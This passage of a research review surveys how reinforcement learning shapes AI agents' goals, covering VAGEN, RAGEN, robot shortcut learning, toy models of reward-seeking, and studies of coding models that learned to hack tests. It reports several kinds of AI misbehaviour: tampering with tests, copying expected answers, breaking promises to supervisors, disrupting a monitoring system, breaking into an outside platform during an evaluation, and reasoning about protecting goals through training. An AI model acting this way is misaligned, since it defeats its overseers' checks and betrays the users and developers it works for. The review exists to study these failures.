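Here $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text, and the first term inside the brackets is the ordinary attention score. Adding $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of every image token relative to text by $e^\lambda$, so a value of 0.5 would raise that relative weight by about 65%. The model still receives the same information. Accuracy rose from 28.89% to 33.89% in FrozenLake, from 25.00% to 27.86% in Sokoban, from 78.75% to 80.50% in Navigation and from 82.22% to 83.33% in EzPoints. Adding $\lambda$ to the scores of text tokens instead lowered accuracy in FrozenLake to 23.33%.

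These results are consistent in direction but small. With 180 test images, the gain in FrozenLake was nine images and the gain in EzPoints was two. The researchers tested the change only on still images, so it is unclear whether more attention to the image helps an agent win. The study's best-supported finding is that online training eased a limit on how well the model used what it saw. The study doesn't establish what the agents were pursuing, and an agent that attends more to an image could still rely on the wrong thing in it.

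### Rewarding the agent's account of the world

One response to late reward is to reward something at every turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, had the same 3B model describe what it saw, reason about what to do and predict what would come next. A second language model compared the description $\hat s_t$ and the prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ with the true states $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, which the environment can report:

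$$r_t=0.5\,m(\hat s_t,s_t)+0.5\,m(\hat s_{t+1},s_{t+1})+r_t^{\text{format}}+r_t^{\text{task}}$$

The score $m$ runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The other terms reward the required format and success at the task.

VAGEN also changes credit assignment by splitting it into two steps. It first computes an advantage for each turn from that turn's reward and the changes in the critic's estimates between turns. It then passes each turn's advantage back through that turn's tokens. If the factor of 0.99 applies once per turn, a reward three turns later keeps a weight of 0.97 at the turn level, even if those turns contain 600 tokens.

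The researchers tested the method on Sokoban, FrozenLake, navigation, a simulated robot arm and redrawing images as code. The untrained model's average score was 0.21. Training it to write descriptions and predictions, without rewarding their accuracy, raised this to 0.76, and the full method reached 0.82. In Sokoban, the full method raised success from 0.61 to 0.79. On the robot arm, both versions did about equally well in training, but in new scenes the full method scored 0.97 and the other version 0.91. This suggests rewarding accurate descriptions can make a policy less dependent on the scenes it trained in.

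Written reasoning isn't always necessary. Agents trained to act without writing reasoning solved 57% of Sokoban levels, the same share as agents that could reason however they liked. But in navigation, the agents without reasoning never succeeded, while the others succeeded 67% of the time. Plausible reasoning before a good move is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced the move.

The agents' descriptions became formulaic over time. Early in training, navigation agents mentioned tables, rubbish bins and the smoothness of the floor. Later, they wrote sentences like "I will move forward-left to reach the pot". This happened with or without the reward for accurate descriptions. By itself it is fairly harmless, since the sentences still name the right object and direction, and the task needs little else.

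In FrozenLake, some templates stopped matching the image. Agents often wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift", where the gift is the goal. One reason is that the judge is told to count any prediction as correct if the player has reached the goal, so the sentence is safe at the end of every successful run. Late in training, agents also wrote it when the gift was still above them and to the right. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, and found it more pronounced with turn-level credit, which made the agents better at finding whatever earned reward.

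To counter it, they had a language model convert each description into a list of objects and relations, which a program compared with the true list. The program computed an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's statements that are true, with recall $R$, the share of the true facts that it states:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If there are four facts to report and an agent makes three statements, two of them true, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.57. In Sokoban, the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward when one of the agent's most frequent sentences scored below 0.7. This let agents keep using a template where it was true.

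The gift sentence is good evidence of a learned heuristic. The agent produced it in situations where it was false, and the judge, which was as much a part of this agent's training environment as the ice, scored predictions in a way that favored the sentence.

### Reasoning that ignores the situation

Templates also appear when there is no judge to exploit. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained text-only language models on simple games and an online shop. In some of the games, the agents improved and then collapsed, and their varied reasoning gave way to a few fixed phrases, a pattern the researchers call an "Echo Trap". In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards between attempts fell sharply at step 40, while average reward collapsed only at step 90. Training only on the half of the situations with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that game. When the reward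 depended only on success, the models wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game.

Developers commonly watch for collapse by measuring entropy, which is higher when a model's outputs are more varied. The latest version of the project, described by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, shows how this measure can mislead. The total variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ over inputs $X$ has two parts:

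$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input, and the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. Their sum is the total entropy of the reasoning, $H(Z)$. Suppose a model faces four equally common situations. If it writes a different, fixed text for each, the mutual information is 2 bits and the conditional entropy is 0. If it instead picks one of four stock texts with equal probability whatever the situation, the mutual information is 0 and the conditional entropy is 2 bits. The total entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the second model ignores its input, a failure that the researchers call template collapse.

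The test for collapse computes how probable a piece of reasoning is under each input in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, its probability should usually be highest under the input that produced it. With 64 inputs and complete collapse, this would happen only 1.56% of the time. Across training runs, an estimate of mutual information had a moderate correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of entropy had slightly negative correlations.

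The proposed cause is too little variation in reward. When rewards barely differ in a situation, the task contributes little to the update. But training usually includes other terms, which keep the model close to its starting point or encourage varied output, and these have equal force in every situation, regardless of the input. If many situations have little variation in reward, these terms dominate the update. Dropping those situations from each update improved both performance and the dependence of reasoning on the input in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

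Template collapse is therefore a poor example of a heuristic shaped by the environment. An agent learns to "go right" because going right earns reward, whereas a collapsed template can spread because reward hardly distinguishes it from anything else. Filtering can't make up for missing exploration either, because it drops the tasks that the agent always fails along with those it has already mastered.

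### Robots that follow the scene

The clearest cases of rules tied to visual cues come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The policies in the next three studies learned by imitating demonstrations, so their failures reflect bias in the data rather than an effect of online reinforcement learning.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave such robots new instructions in simulated scenes from their training. A policy called π0.5 carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the scene's original training task 60.9% of the time. With no instruction, it still completed 51.7% of the standard tasks.

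The researchers then removed the object used in the original task. The average success rate on the new instructions across three policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been distracting the robots from tasks they could do. They still failed 60% of the time without it, perhaps because of ordinary limits in skill or understanding.

The reason lies in how people collect demonstrations. They often repeat one task in one scene, so the scene alone reveals the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound on how much the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ can reveal about each other once the scene $v$ is known:

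$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

If every scene comes with a single instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and a policy can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without reading the instruction. Lian and colleagues trained policies on images alone, and these policies nearly matched those given instructions in three groups of tasks where each scene had one task. In a fourth group, where the same scene came with several tasks, the image-only policies succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for policies given instructions.

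Training data do not fully determine whether a model learns a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models did the task associated with the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, never made this error, but variants of it built on other vision-language models were more prone to it. In all the models that the researchers examined internally, the camera cue entered in the early layers, but the models differed in how far the instruction corrected it later. Training the visual features to be less useful for identifying the task reduced reliance on the camera angle and often eliminated it.

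Online training could produce the same kind of rule. If each training scene always came with the same instruction, an agent that ignored its instructions would earn as much reward as one that read them, just as "go right" earns as much as "get the coin". Exploring the scene more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the reward still wouldn't depend on reading the instruction.

### Agents that operate screens

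Agents that operate graphical interfaces look at a screen and click, type and scroll as a person would. The survey by Hu and colleagues gives a good reason to train them online. If an agent trained to imitate demonstrations makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it makes about one mistake in a 100-step task, but that mistake can lead to a screen that no demonstration covered, where the agent may keep making mistakes until the end. An agent trained online experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them.

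Collecting this experience is slow and risky, though. Real interfaces take half a second to two seconds to respond to each action. At one second per action, 128 runs of 100 steps would take over three and a half hours if they ran one after another. Mistaken clicks can also delete files or buy things, so developers often start with recorded data and do only part of the training online.

Limited exploration can cause an agent to keep repeating a mistake. Hu and colleagues describe a "confidence trap", in which a model gives the wrong button such a high probability that it never tries the right one. If the right button has a probability of 0.1%, eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time, so reward can almost never correct the mistake. InfiGUI-G1 proposes several buttons at once and receives more reward for finding the right one with fewer proposals. A wrong choice that persists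 because of a confidence trap may be a habit from earlier training, and its persistence shows only that online training never tested the alternative.

Other failures involve vision. In experiments with InfiGUI-G1 and another system, clicks were less accurate when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Some newer agents learn to crop or zoom into the screen before clicking. The survey also warns of "visual forgetting", where training a model to press particular buttons makes it worse at recognising images in general. The gains Zhang and colleagues found do not rule this out, because their questions were about the same environments the agents trained in.

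These agents can also exploit their rewards. A program can check whether a web address or database entry has changed, but many tasks need an AI judge, which agents can learn to satisfy without completing the task. One system accepts a success only if repeated judgements all agree, and another retrains its judge on the current agent's behaviour. According to Hu and colleagues, keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it is still an open problem.

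The survey's best example of rules shaped by the environment comes from work done between about 2015 and 2022. Researchers trained small networks by trial and error on simple artificial web pages, and the agents often came to depend on a page's particular layout or underlying code. Today's agents start from models that can already recognize a search box, so they have less need of such rules. But a high success rate on familiar pages doesn't rule them out. To check, developers would have to change the pages, for example by moving the search box.

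## Does more varied training produce reward-seeking?

A rule tied to the position of a search box stops earning reward once the training pages differ enough, but thinking about what the grader will accept can still earn reward on every page, because every page has a grader. Under the behavioural selection model, more varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking. A recent toy model shows when this would happen, and experiments on language models trained to write code have begun to test parts of the idea.

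### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* (2026) divides a language model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other attempt it relies on local skill, meaning heuristics that work in that environment but may not help elsewhere. If a share $p$ of attempts are reward-seeking, the expected reward is

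$$p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

where $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average rewards of the two kinds. The share $p$ is the model's propensity to seek reward. Both skills improve with practice, at rates that depend on what the post calls their learnabilities, and the kind of attempt that the model makes more often gets more practice.

Training makes whichever kind earns more reward more common. As a simplified illustration (the post's own equations have more parts), suppose the log-odds of reward-seeking grow at a rate equal to its advantage in skill:

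$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=s_R-s_L$$

The log-odds are about −4.6 at a propensity of 1% and zero at 50%. With a constant advantage of 0.3, going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/0.3, or about 15 units of time.

The advantage may not last that long. Suppose the local skill improves steadily and catches up after 10 units. The average advantage over that period is 0.15, so the log-odds rise by only 1.5, and the propensity for reward-seeking stops at about 4%. From then on both kinds of attempt earn the same reward, so training favours neither, and most attempts still use the local heuristic.

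Reward-seeking can also prevail without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough. A commenter on the post suggests this might happen because a model that thinks explicitly about reward may be more likely to try effective strategies, even if it is bad at them at first, and may be able to use what it learns in other tasks.

### Why variety can tip the balance

The last factor is transfer, which is how much training in one environment changes the model's propensity or skill in another. Suppose there are several environments like the one above, and raising the log-odds of reward-seeking in one raises them by a tenth as much in each of the others. With 31 environments, the log-odds rise 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4 times as fast as with one. If local skills don't transfer, each still takes 10 units of time to catch up, and in that time the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 6 instead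 of 1.5.

| Number of environments | Final propensity if only reward-seeking transfers | Final propensity if local skills transfer equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 11 | 17% | 4% |
| 21 | 48% | 4% |
| 31 | 80% | 4% |

In the last column, practice in the other environments also speeds up the local skills. With 31 environments, these skills catch up in 2.5 units. Reward-seeking then spreads four times as fast but has only a quarter of the time to do so, so variety makes no difference. In this illustration, the effect of variety depends on whether reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with.

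Similarly, in the full model, reward-seeking wins above a critical number of environments if it has an initial advantage and transfers well while local skills hardly transfer. This number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the critical number by a roughly constant factor. The pattern also appeared in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills.

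### What the toy model assumes

*Physics of RL* explicitly assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that both kinds can eventually reach the same maximum reward, that the effects of transfer from different environments add up, and that training covers all the environments at once. It also assumes that getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't improve the other, which it calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A model that has learned to debug code can presumably debug it whether or not it is thinking about the grader. According to the post, dropping this assumption would probably make reward-seeking easier to reach, because reward-seeking attempts could then also draw on local skills.

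A commenter points out that the model includes no penalty for the resources a skill uses. If a network has limited capacity, one reward-seeking skill that works everywhere might take up less of it than hundreds of local skills. But if reward-seeking always has to rely on the local skill to do the task, the extra reasoning is wasted. The commenter adds that transfer can't be what defines reward-seeking, since arithmetic also transfers well. Varied training should strengthen every general skill, including honest problem-solving.

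The assumed advantage matters at least as much. In the illustration, if honest work already earns full reward, $s_R-s_L$ is zero and reward-seeking never spreads, no matter how many environments there are. So variety would favour reward-seeking mainly when the environments have flawed rewards, or when the model has to work out what a grader wants before it can score well.

A model's starting tendencies can also outweigh differences in reward for a long time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can solve 80% of tasks honestly or collect full reward on all of them by hacking. Each update reinforces a strategy in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If the model tries the honest strategy 30% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and otherwise fails, its average reward is 0.25. The push toward honest work is then 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.25)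 = 0.165, which is 22 times the push toward hacking, 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075. The model therefore learns honest work first, but it switches to hacking with enough further training.

When two motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour, whichever is more common at the start becomes more dominant. Geodesic's model has only one task, so it doesn't show whether a variety of tasks would weaken this effect.

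### Training on many kinds of loophole

The toy-model results need support from real training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available language models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Earlier experiments had usually offered one to three hacks that worked on every problem. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted their models to have to use a wider range of hacks and examine each task to find one that worked. They did not teach the models about the hacks beforehand, but let the models discover them.

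Both models learned to hack reliably, by tampering with tests, copying expected answers and interfering with the software that ran the checks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, whereas Kimi never announced it. In one group of tasks, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them. Both models still found one that did, so these environments were less varied than they looked.

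The hacking carried over to some new situations. The trained models hacked far more than the originals on impossible programming problems, in a chess task where cheating was possible, and in a set of tasks built to measure reward hacking. In another new task, the models could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than they were allowed. The trained model found a different hack and did the slow calculations before the timed part began.

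Elsewhere the transfer was weak. In a maze task, the models could access the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked. The few times they found it, they exploited it successfully. In a number-guessing task, they explored very little, though they took the best-rewarded action once they happened to find it. Often they tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, sometimes after misjudging what the task rewarded.

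Yudelson and Ivanov infer that training produced a set of hacking strategies and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive to get reward. They argue that a general drive should have raised scores fairly evenly wherever a reward could be exploited. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the models could search for exploits equally well everywhere. A reward-seeking model that was bad at exploring unfamiliar environments would produce the same uneven results. The researchers mention this possibility and add that a small penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged exploration. They also had less success training Kimi, and nearly all their environments involved software.

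Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the outcome worse with reverse inoculation, which means telling a model during training that hacking is forbidden and a sign of bad character while still rewarding it. The aim is to produce misbehaviour for study by teaching the model to defy instructions it associates with being good. When they added such an instruction partway through training, hacking dropped briefly and then recovered. After about 50 further steps, the model hacked slightly more on impossible problems, but its behaviour was otherwise unchanged. The model never mentioned the instruction in its written reasoning.

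### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward hacking doesn't reliably indicate reward-seeking, because a model may hack out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the motive more directly by changing what a model believed its grader wanted and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

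The simplest way to do this would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models often recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The documents describe what various parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences.

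Changing one belief was not enough to show what motivated a model. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and follow the grader's preference to help them.

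The solution was to set the grader against somebody else. One copy of a model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, while another party $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. The features were matters of style with no correct answer, so the model had little other reason to choose one. Because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, the researchers also compared log-odds:

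$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{R(G_f,D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f,D_{\neg f})}-\ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f},D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)}$$

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still favored the grader slightly on average. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing tendency to favor the grader. This is plausible, since the training did move the model toward users. It also means that the method detects changes in a model more reliably than it ranks the parties by how much the model favors them.

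### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the model OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every combination of parties, coding styles and directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

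The grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too, so this is good evidence that the change had to do with the grader. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

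The promise-breaking task also tested honesty. In it, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but can get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
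|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents, perhaps because it already acted as if graders reward finished tasks. Judged only by the 9%, it would have seemed the more honest of the two checkpoints. A second test, in which an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed a similar pattern.

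The checkpoints' written reasoning about graders would have been a poor substitute for this measurement. In a separate set of tests, they reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, with hardly any difference between early and late checkpoints.

The results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training settings extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in another model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't instill the beliefs.

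The o3 result also concerns the amount of reinforcement learning, not its variety. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Yudelson and Ivanov trained otherwise identical models on different numbers of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar test, using small models in which researchers could set the initial propensity and measure transfer directly. Until someone runs it, the claim that variety itself produces reward-seeking rests mainly on the toy model.

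### Two readings of what are probably the same models

Højmark and colleagues also measured two reward hackers that Redwood Research had given them. These started from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b and had learned to hack in coding tasks scored by tests. The table shows their grader gaps on the list-building style in short programming tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Average over all grader pairings, before and after hacking training | Grader against users, before and after |
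|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 → 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

These are very probably the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, or versions of them, though neither publication says so. The base models and the type of training match, and both teams thank Aghyad Deeb, who answered one team's questions about the models and supplied test environments to the other. In both accounts, the GPT-OSS model hacked more and was more explicit about it.

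Højmark and colleagues infer that training had produced a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a set of narrow tricks, because the documents never mentioned the exploits that the hackers had learned. Yudelson and Ivanov, however, are "pretty certain" that their models had not acquired a general drive for reward.

Both could be largely right, because the tests require different things of a model. The synthetic documents describe what the grader rewards, so the model only has to write its code that way. In the maze, it had to infer that the reward might be exploitable, search for the relevant file and understand it. A model might readily use information about what a grader rewards when given it, but make little effort to find it otherwise. In the corridor, such an agent would walk to whichever square a sign marks as rewarded but wouldn't go looking for the sign.

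The choice of tasks also matters. The 86-point figure comes from short Python problems, which resemble the hackers' training, and Yudelson and Ivanov also found their largest gains on tasks close to training. Højmark and colleagues saw larger gaps in most of their other tests too, but all of those tests involved writing code. A learned rule to satisfy the grader when writing code would explain a large gap, even if the model did not seek reward on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, since they define reward-seeking as a matter of degree within a particular range of situations. One could test how far it extends by repeating the measurement on tasks such as planning a journey or answering a medical question, with documents describing a grader's preferences for those tasks.

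A developer who knows the GPT-OSS hacker's beliefs about its grader can predict its coding style quite well, but cannot assume that it will find every loophole in a new environment or that it will leave an obvious one unexploited.

### Does hacking spread into other misconduct?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat will become malicious in general. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow leads to broad misbehaviour. In the original experiment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice and say that AI should enslave humans.

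In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about possible hacks, either through planted documents or in its prompt, and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. After the model learned to hack, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Preventing hacking during training, or including varied safety tasks, reduced these behaviors.

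Yudelson and Ivanov ran the same six misalignment tests on their models and found almost no misalignment. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, which it also did before training. The models' answers to general questions about their goals and values didn't change either.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got an intermediate result when they repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and three hacks. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings, but misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned of these runs had overall misalignment scores between 4% and 6.4%. Runs with planted documents reached 12.8%, but most of that came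 from one test, Frame Colleague. Two runs of the same small model, differing only in random seed, had misbehavior rates of 65% and 39% on that test. GPT-OSS 120b, which Yudelson and Ivanov also trained, showed only a minimal increase in misalignment in the prompted runs.

The planted documents might be part of the explanation. Golechha and colleagues found that training on them raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Documents about hacking may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait of a bad character. But Anthropic's model also became misaligned when it learned about the hacks from its prompt, so the documents can't be the full explanation.

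Yudelson and Ivanov consider several other explanations. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced emergent misalignment in both of their models, so the models are capable of it. Variety might even protect against it, since a model that uses the same trick every time might come to treat cheating as part of its identity, while one that needs many tricks might learn them as separate techniques. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of this after seeing the results, and that too little training would produce a similar outcome. A commenter adds that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and were never published, so the published record may make the effect look more common than it is.

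Low misalignment scores, however, are not evidence against reward-seeking. Praising tyranny in a conversation wouldn't particularly help a reward-seeking model satisfy its grader, and behaving well could help if the conversation looks like a test. OpenAI researchers quoted in the discussion of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* report that a model that often seemed to seek reward never adopted a villainous persona in their tests. The scores therefore help show whether reward hacking changes a model's general character, but they provide little evidence about whether the model will put a grader's wishes above a user's.

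### Exploits that carry over

The toy model works only if some part of reward-seeking transfers between environments. Work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning suggests that exploits can transfer. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen trained language models in four games, each with a deliberate flaw. In one, a model graded its own answers and faced only occasional audits, so it learned to claim that it was always right. In another, a model's score depended on how much the wording of its summaries overlapped with a reference, and it wrote summaries that scored well but were less useful.

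Models that had learned one exploit were generally better at another, or discovered it sooner. A second model also cheated more after it was fine-tuned on the outputs of a model that had learned an exploit. Transfer like this would help a strategy spread through varied training. It doesn't establish that the models were reasoning about reward, since a habit of looking for shortcuts or a familiar way of tampering with a score could also carry over.

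In one of the games, models learned a heuristic as clearly tied to context as "go right", instead of a general strategy. They received harmless and harmful requests written in different styles, and learned to behave safely when the style resembled a test. They had picked up on the wording rather than learned a principle of safety, although from the outside their behavior might look like a calculated attempt to fool an examiner.

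EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that researchers could not get high rates of hacking in any reinforcement learning run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed, so counting every solution that passes a weak test but fails a strict one as a hack would overstate how much a model cheats. Hacking may also have stayed rare because the models never sampled the exploits.

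### Signs outside these experiments

Developers have also found models attending to their graders in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic reduced the internal signal for grader awareness in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward. Passages quoted in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describe the effects of this change as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders like, with no large increase in misbehaviour.

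In a more serious case, agents broke into an outside platform during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. Yudelson and Ivanov's models seldom searched for this kind of information.

Apollo Research described a different kind of reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). The model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would affect later models, apparently to protect goals it believed its developers wanted.

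A model that reasons this way may satisfy a grader as a means to another goal, and the grader gap cannot distinguish this from wanting the grader's approval for its own sake. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the team behind the contrastive measurement, guesses that current models mostly want approval for its own sake. It suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that wants only approval should behave the same, while one that is protecting a goal should stop trying to please graders who can't affect that goal. The paper also expects reverse inoculation to increase reward-seeking sharply, because each rewarded hack then teaches the model to put reward above an explicit instruction. Yudelson and Ivanov's test does not settle whether this happens, because it looked for hacking and misalignment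 and did not measure the grader gap.

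## Can behaviour in new situations be predicted from the training history?

Højmark and colleagues could measure a model's tendency to follow its grader only once the model existed. A developer would rather know beforehand what training will produce, and the training objective alone can't determine that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general what the corridor example illustrates, that if two goals fit the training environment equally well, training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. But the outcome may still depend on things a forecaster can find out, such as which tasks came first and which features the network learns most easily.

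### Coloured shapes in a maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) looks for this kind of dependence in small maze-solving agents. Each episode takes place in a new 8×8 maze in which about a fifth of the squares are walls. The agent sees the maze as an image and has to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps if it hasn't reached the object.

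Every agent went through one or two training stages of 3 million PPO steps each. Twelve agents each learned to fetch one kind of object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Copies of these agents then went through a second stage with a red or black goal, producing 96 more agents. Brown and Young also trained 190 agents with distractors, which are extra objects that give no reward.

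Each test maze contained two objects. Four colours and six shapes made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, including some with a colour and shapes that had never been goals. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. Agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between objects, so the reward could not have taught them which of two to prefer. An agent trained on red crosses might prefer red objects, crosses or neither.

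### One score per object

The agents might simply have behaved erratically when they had a choice. To check, Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit a single list of scores, one per object:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose an agent picks a red cross over a red diamond 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. It picks the red diamond over a black ring 88% of the time, a difference of 2. The cross then scores 3 more than the ring, so the agent should pick the cross over the ring 95% of the time. If it usually picked the ring, no list of scores could describe its choices.

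The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

This coherent behaviour doesn't require planning. An agent that steps toward whichever object looks more like its training goal would have consistent scores too. The scores also average over 100 random mazes, with one score per object, so they can't capture the effect of distance. Mini and colleagues found that distance affected whether their agent went for the cheese.

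### What earlier training leaves behind

To see what the scores depend on, Brown and Young averaged them over all the objects that share a feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. Of the individual features, crosses had the largest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the smallest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

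Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had given it any reward for 3 million steps.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Reversing the order of two stages could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably if their goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

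### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young then tried to derive these preferences from the list of training goals alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

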